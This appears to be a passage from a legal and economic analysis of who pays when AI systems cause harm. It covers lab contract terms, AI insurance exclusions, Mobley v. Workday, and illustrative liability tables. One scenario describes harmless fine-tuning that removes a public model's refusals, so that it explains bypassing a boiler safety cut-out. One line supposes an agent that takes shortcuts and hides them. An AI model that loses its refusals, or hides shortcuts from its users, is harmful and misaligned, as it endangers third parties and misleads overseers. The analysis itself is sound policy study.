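OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 sets out the ordinary business terms in full. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. According to the site's machine-written summary, the new version keeps the cap of 12 months' fees.

Google spreads its terms over several documents, including the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024, since updated), its terms for US government buyers, and Google Cloud's undated list of AI services with an extra indemnity. SaaSGuard (2026), a site that grades contract terms, quotes Google Cloud's liability cap.

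| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must judge whether the output is suitable? | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Does the laboratory promise accurate output? | No | No, only that the service matches its documentation | No |
| What is the usual cap on liability? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services |
| Which claims against the customer does the laboratory cover? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, for listed paid services |
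| Which claims against the laboratory does the customer cover? | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Those related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those arising from its own materials or forbidden uses |

If the employer pays a rejected applicant $100,000 and a court assigns half the fault to the laboratory, the employer would normally seek $50,000 from the laboratory. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit its recovery to $6,000. The employer might get nothing, because the Anthropic and OpenAI terms also exclude indirect losses, and an arbitrator might count a payment to a third party as an indirect loss. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and OpenAI's 2025 cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

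If the applicant sues the laboratory instead, the contract can make the laboratory's customer pay. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the customer cover any third-party claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer broke no rule. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it could cover a dispute over how the model ranked a CV, because the CV is an input. The customer does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

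Both companies apply the cap to their own liability and to their customers' liability, but not to indemnities. The employer can therefore recover at most $6,000 for a bad model, while its duty to indemnify the laboratory has no limit. Colorado's 2026 Act voids some of these indemnities in discrimination cases. European law prevents a manufacturer from excluding its liability to an injured person, but may allow it to exclude liability to its customer.

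The intellectual property indemnity shows that standard terms can put a risk on the company best able to control it. Only the developer knows what it trained the model on, and Anthropic's indemnity expressly covers claims about training data. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the indemnity for infringing output does not apply if the customer knew the output was likely to infringe, or disabled or ignored relevant safety features. It also does not apply if the customer altered the output, lacked rights to its input or fine-tuning files, faces a trademark claim over commercial use, or took the material from a third party's service. The indemnity gives OpenAI a reason to stop its models from copying, and the exclusions give customers a reason to leave the safety features on.

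A laboratory could similarly promise to cover discrimination claims that its own testing should have prevented, provided that the customer kept to approved uses and left the safeguards in place. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement includes such a promise. Discrimination depends more than copying does on the customer's criteria and cut-off scores, which would justify putting conditions on the promise but not omitting it altogether.

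An employer that buys a finished tool may receive even less protection. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, makes customers follow its own suppliers' terms but does not cover them against claims that the output infringes someone's rights. In terms effective from December 2024, it also tells customers to verify all outputs themselves. The employer is therefore bound by the model developer's restrictions, but the developer's indemnity may protect only the software firm.

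### Telling a safety rule from a legal defence

Google's 2024 terms forbid developers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. ConductAtlas's summary of the 2026 version still lists medical and safety-critical uses as forbidden. Such a ban can prevent injuries if the laboratory has not tested its model for medicine, and it gives the laboratory grounds to cut off customers that ignore the ban. Anthropic, for example, can ask customers for information to verify how they use its service and can suspend those that break its usage policy.

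The same ban can also limit the laboratory's liability in Colorado and its duty to cooperate under the EU AI Act. Google's 2019 terms for US government buyers went further by making any high-risk use "at Customer's own risk", with the customer solely liable for the results. That wording only determines who pays and doesn't prevent the use. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

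The best evidence of why a developer restricts a use is how it responds to breaches. A developer that wants to prevent a use will look for it, warn or suspend customers, and block the relevant requests where it can. It will not advertise the model for that use or pay its sales staff to sell it for that purpose. Records of suspended accounts, marketing material and revenue by industry would help a court determine the restriction's purpose, and the developer holds most of them.

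A useful restriction also makes clear what the customer must avoid. OpenAI's November terms bar users of ChatGPT for Healthcare from analysing medical images or heart traces. A hospital can follow that rule, and OpenAI can build software to detect such uploads. The same terms state more generally that OpenAI's services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment" of any condition. Yet they also tell users of the healthcare product not to rely mainly on its output in "decision-making about a patient", which assumes that some will consult it for such decisions. The product has other uses, such as drafting letters, but the general statement seems more useful for OpenAI's legal defence than for guiding doctors.

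The terms on "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, make users responsible for the agents' actions and for oversight suited to the task. This includes some risks that users cannot control. A shop owner can set a spending limit and read an email before the agent sends it, but she cannot retrain an agent that tends to take shortcuts and hide them.

Courts or legislators could let a laboratory rely on a use restriction only if it took reasonable steps to enforce it. But enforcement requires the laboratory to monitor its customers' traffic, which many customers would dislike for confidentiality reasons.

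### How insurers treated AI losses in 2025 and 2026

Traditional liability policies that do not mention AI may still cover losses from it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies on directors' liability, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

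In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, released three optional exclusions for general business liability:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI causes the loss |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products cover |

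ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language model that returns a water temperature probably meets that definition. If the heating firm's insurer adopted the third form, the firm would have to pay the scalded tenant from its own funds. The forms matter less for the hiring tool, because employers and software firms usually insure against discrimination claims under other policies. Berkley's exclusion could remove the software firm's cover for professional errors.

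Nobody yet knows how many insurers use these forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that she expected rapid adoption in most types of insurance, but that market pressure might hold some insurers back. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that many small business owners do not know their policy may contain an exclusion. Insurers have reason to worry about the number of claims. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978% from 2021 to 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, whereas most fires affect one building.

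Some insurers now sell explicit cover for AI risks. Lerner (2026), in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, reported the first notices of such cover in April, though the law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common. Fenwick compares this with cyber insurance, which began as silent cover and became a separate product after insurers excluded cyber risks from other policies. Dedicated AI policies predate the ISO forms. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A bias already present at that assessment might not count as a decline.

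Insurance could encourage safer models if premiums depended on how safe the model was. In the earlier retraining example, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge each deployer $5,000 less for the safer version, and the deployer could use that saving to pay the laboratory a higher fee. If the insurer charges the same for every model, an insured deployer gains nothing by choosing the safer one.

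McMullin thought some insurers might charge extra to cover AI risks instead of excluding them, but Insurance Journal gives no example of a premium that depends on which model a business uses. Such a premium would be hard to set because laboratories replace their models before insurers can collect much data on claims. Insurers could use public tests such as Gray Swan's as a rough guide to some hazards.

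### Companies too small to pay

An exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to prevent accidents, because it must pay for them itself. This effect is much weaker for a company with few assets, because it can't pay more than it has (the judgment-proof problem). Suppose a software firm worth $100,000 sells a tool that has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. For $5,000 a year, the firm could halve that chance and avoid $10,000 of expected harm. But the firm can lose only $100,000, so the precaution saves it only $500 a year in expected losses.

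The next table shows how different rules would change this. It leaves out insurers' own costs and assumes the laboratory is also liable for the harm.

| Rule | Firm's saving from the precaution | Laboratory's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Firm alone must pay | $500 | $0 |
| Compulsory $2 million cover, premium reflects the precaution | $10,000 | $0 |
| Compulsory $2 million cover, same premium for every firm | $0 | $0 |
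| Joint and several liability, no insurance | $500 | $9,500 |

Compulsory insurance always helps the victim, but it encourages care only if the insurer can observe the precaution and price it. The required amount matters too. With a minimum of $1 million, the precaution would lower the premium by $5,000, which is exactly what the precaution costs. Legislators would also have to make sure that insurers offer the cover. If the law required cover while insurers were starting to exclude AI from their policies, careful small firms might have to close.

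Under joint liability the software firm still has little reason to act, but the laboratory must pay the $1.9 million that the firm cannot. An indemnity from the firm would not help, because the firm would have no money left to pay it. Small customers are the least able to refuse or honour such an indemnity. The laboratory could protect itself by paying for the $5,000 precaution, requiring customers with dangerous uses to carry insurance, or making the model safer.

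A laboratory could also stop selling to small firms, which would reduce competition among system builders. A law could limit this by applying joint liability only to serious physical injury, or only to losses above the insured amount. Neither limit would have much effect on a laboratory that publishes its weights, because the laboratory cannot check whether the firms using them have insurance.

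## The same failures under each set of rules

A company that must correct a fault under one law may only have to disclose it under another, and may have no duty under a third. Three failures illustrate the differences: a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, a health chatbot whose answer injures a user, and a public model that stops refusing dangerous requests after a business fine-tunes it. The costs, shares and probabilities in these cases are only illustrative.

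### A hiring tool that marks down older applicants

If the bias comes from the laboratory's original model, the laboratory can fix it at the lowest cost by retraining the model once for all its customers, but none of the laws requires it to. In Colorado, the laboratory has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, and it has no duty at all if it never offered the model for hiring. Under the EU AI Act, the laboratory must give the software firm information, and the firm must reduce the bias or stop selling the tool. Rejected applicants would seek compensation from the employer and perhaps from the software firm. Standard contracts make it hard for either of them to recover that money from the laboratory.

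Suppose instead that the original model is fair, but the software firm tuned it on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people. The firm can correct the training examples and tune the model again for perhaps $5,000. From 2 December 2027, the EU will require the firm to correct or withdraw the tool. Colorado requires it only to disclose a bias it knows about, although a court that finds discrimination must assign the firm a share of the fault. Whether the firm then pays depends largely on whether applicants can sue it directly.

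The fault may also lie with an employer that includes "digital native" in its criteria, a phrase it could rewrite in a minute. Discrimination law already makes the employer liable in both Europe and the United States, and the EU AI Act will require it to suspend a tool it has reason to think presents a risk. Colorado's Act requires only notices and, in some cases, human review. The employer will probably bear the cost if someone sues, but rejected applicants seldom see the criteria it gave the tool.

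### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on suing the software firm is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He alleges that every one of them rejected him. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also alleges that Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job matching the one he already did there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

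Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. Judge Rita Lin let the amended case proceed in July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

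The theory does not cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor knows this but doesn't tell the employers. They would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination, so without agency liability it appeared that nobody would be liable. This example is a persuasive reason to hold vendors liable, since only the vendor in it knows about the fault and can remove it.

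The court also rejected two of Mobley's arguments. It held that Workday was not an employment agency, because the company screened applicants but did not find them. It also held that he had failed to show that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. His case therefore rests on disparate impact, the rule against practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without good reason.

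Workday objected that its tools adapted to each employer's preferences, so there was no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, because so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley.

In May 2025 she allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's recommendation system as one policy affecting all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the results. The plaintiffs needed little evidence at that stage, and Workday could later challenge the group again.

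Workday also argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect those conditions. In June she declined to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters.

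Workday denies the claims. Its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", a spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group's members.

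According to Workday, applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence against the features having caused the rejections, because people who join such a case will mostly have rejections to report. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it.

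Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The agency theory best fits a software firm's biased tuning. The "digital native" example is harder, because the employer chose the phrase but the model interpreted it and lowered the scores. A laboratory that supplies only the base model is probably outside the theory. Its model does some of the delegated work, but the employer delegated that work to the software firm and may never have heard of the laboratory.

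A vendor is much more likely to pay if applicants can sue together, since few would pay for experts to analyse a hiring tool over one lost interview. Federal agencies are also less likely to help applicants now. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

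If applicants sue only the employer, the employer may have to pay the whole cost under federal law. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the main federal law on job discrimination gives an employer no right to recover part of a judgment from another party that shares responsibility. The employer would need a contract term that lets it recover money from the AI vendor, and most vendors cap what they owe.

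### A health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose

A small firm builds a health chatbot on an AI laboratory's hosted model. A user asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take with a cold remedy. The remedy also contains paracetamol, but the chatbot doesn't account for this and recommends a total that damages her liver.

The chatbot firm could have prevented the injury most cheaply, by checking the ingredients against a medicines database before showing the answer. The laboratory could train the model to notice duplicate ingredients, which would protect the users of every health product built on it. Under the figures from the retraining example, the laboratory would train the model this way if it expected to bear more than 40% of the loss, or more than 80% if database checks had already halved the harm.

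Colorado's Act does not cover the chatbot, because advice about tablets does not decide anyone's access to health care. Even a Colorado clinic that used the model to decide whom to treat would probably be exempt from most of the Act. The Act exempts health-care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA from the disclosure and review rules, except in employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

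In the EU, the firm's duties depend on whether the chatbot is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. If it is, the high-risk rules will require the firm to test and correct it from 2 August 2028. A chatbot that offers only general wellness information would probably fall outside those rules. Either way, the laboratory's main duty under the AI Act is to give the firm information about the model.

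The user can claim compensation from the chatbot firm under the European product liability directive, and also from the laboratory if its model was defective. She could collect the full amount from either. Both might argue that the chatbot's answer is not a product. In the United States, she could sue for negligence, and for a product defect if the court treats the chatbot as a product. The laboratory would point to the missing database check and to any terms that forbid medical advice. If the firm had agreed to indemnify the laboratory, it might have to cover the laboratory's costs as well as its own.

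Her evidence is much better than the rejected applicant's, because she has the conversation on her phone and has medical records of the injury. She would find it harder to prove that the model, rather than the firm's instructions, was at fault. The chatbot firm is therefore quite likely to have to pay, unless it goes bankrupt, and the laboratory is less likely to.

### A public model that loses its refusals

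A home-improvement retailer downloads a model with public weights and fine-tunes it on harmless customer conversations. The original model refused to explain how to bypass the safety cut-out on a gas boiler, but the retailer's assistant explains it. A landlord follows the instructions, and carbon monoxide poisons his tenant.

The retailer could have prevented this most easily by testing the model with the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning. If the answers changed, it could have added examples of refusals to the training data or put a filter in front of the model. The laboratory cannot change the retailer's copy, but it could try to train refusals that survive fine-tuning, or publish its refusal tests with the weights so that each business does not have to write its own.

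The EU AI Act probably does not require the retailer to run such a test. The retailer's fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to make it a model provider, and a shop's AI assistant is not a high-risk system. Colorado's Act does not apply either, because the assistant makes no decision about the tenant. The laboratory may have to mitigate systemic risks, but instructions for bypassing one boiler are not one.

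Liability law gives the retailer a stronger reason to act. In Europe, the retailer has probably modified the model enough to count as a manufacturer, so it would be liable even if it had been careful. The landlord's recklessness would not reduce what the retailer owes the tenant. In the United States, the tenant would probably sue for negligence. The lack of any testing would help her, but the retailer could argue that the landlord's deliberate act was the real cause of the harm.

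Suppose the test costs the retailer $1,000 and avoids $5,000 of expected harm. Running it is worthwhile for the retailer if it expects to bear more than 20% of the loss. If the retailer has a 40% chance of having to pay, and would then pay 90% of the loss, its expected share is 36%. It will therefore run the test, provided it knows that harmless examples can remove refusals. Many businesses do not know this.

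The laboratory is much less likely to pay. In Europe, it may qualify for the open-source exemption. If it does not, the tenant would have to show that the original model was defective because its refusals were so easily lost. An American court might also doubt that giving away weights counts as selling a product.

### When the laboratory would pay for a correction

The next table applies the 40% threshold to the laboratory. In every row, a correction costs $200,000 and avoids $500,000 of harm, and fees do not change.

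| Failure | Laboratory's share | Chance of having to pay | Expected share | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bias, model never offered for hiring | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Age bias, model sold for hiring, applicants sue alone | 50% | 10% | 5% | $25,000 |
| Age bias, model sold for hiring, applicants sue together | 50% | 60% | 30% | $150,000 |
| Dose errors, United States | 50% | 20% | 10% | $50,000 |
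| Dose errors, Europe | 50% | 50% | 25% | $125,000 |
| Dose errors, Europe, chatbot firms bankrupt | 100% | 50% | 50% | $250,000 |
| Refusals lost after fine-tuning, public weights | 10% | 20% | 2% | $10,000 |

On these assumptions, the laboratory pays for the correction only when its customers are bankrupt and joint liability leaves it with the whole loss. The assumed chances of having to pay for dose errors are lower than for the heating controller, because defendants can more easily argue that a chatbot's words are not a product.

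The two rows on age bias in a model sold for hiring show how much may depend on rulings like those in *Mobley*. When applicants sue together, the laboratory's expected share is six times as large, but still below the 40% threshold. If the correction cost $100,000 instead of $200,000, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the laboratory would make the correction in three of the seven rows.

In the first row, any pressure on the laboratory has to come through its fees. If software firms and employers expected to pay for 60% of the harm, retraining would save them $300,000. The laboratory would have to collect two-thirds of that saving to cover the cost of retraining.

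### Who must correct the fault and who need only disclose it

In the table, "correct" means a company must remove the fault, stop the use or pay for the harm it causes. "Inform" means it can leave the fault in place if it passes on the required information. The Colorado column covers only the duties that the 2026 Act creates, and the next column covers federal and state discrimination claims.

| Fault, and the company best able to fix it | Colorado's 2026 Act | US discrimination law | EU AI Act | EU product liability | US product liability and negligence |
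|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased base model: laboratory | Neither, or inform if sold for hiring | Probably neither | Inform | Neither | Neither |
| Biased tuning: software firm | Inform | Correct, if the agency theory holds | Correct, from December 2027 | Neither | Neither |
| Age-coded criteria: employer | Inform | Correct | Correct, from December 2027 | Neither | Neither |
| Missing dose check: chatbot firm | Neither | Neither | Correct, if a medical device | Correct | Correct |
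| Dose errors across many products: laboratory | Neither | Neither | Inform | Correct | Unsettled |
| Refusals lost in fine-tuning: retailer | Neither | Neither | Probably neither | Correct | Correct |
| Refusals that fine-tuning easily removes: laboratory | Neither | Neither | Correct, for systemic risks only | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The Colorado and EU rules differ most on the software firm's biased tuning. If the firm sells the same version in both places, it will have to correct the bias for the EU, and applicants in Colorado would benefit too. If it keeps separate versions, it could leave the bias in the Colorado one, disclose it to customers there, and risk being sued.

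The laboratory can correct both the biased base model and the dose errors by retraining, but European product liability makes it pay only for the dose errors, because the directive covers liver damage but not a lost interview. The laboratory's liability therefore depends on the type of harm the victim suffered, not on how easily the laboratory could have prevented it.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators little basis for ordering the retailer to test its assistant in advance, but the EU's product liability directive makes the retailer pay once someone has been harmed. Relying on liability works only if the retailer foresees the risk and has enough money to compensate the victim.

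Under the AI Act, the laboratory's only duty to correct a model concerns systemic risks, and that duty would not help the tenant, the chatbot user or the rejected applicant.
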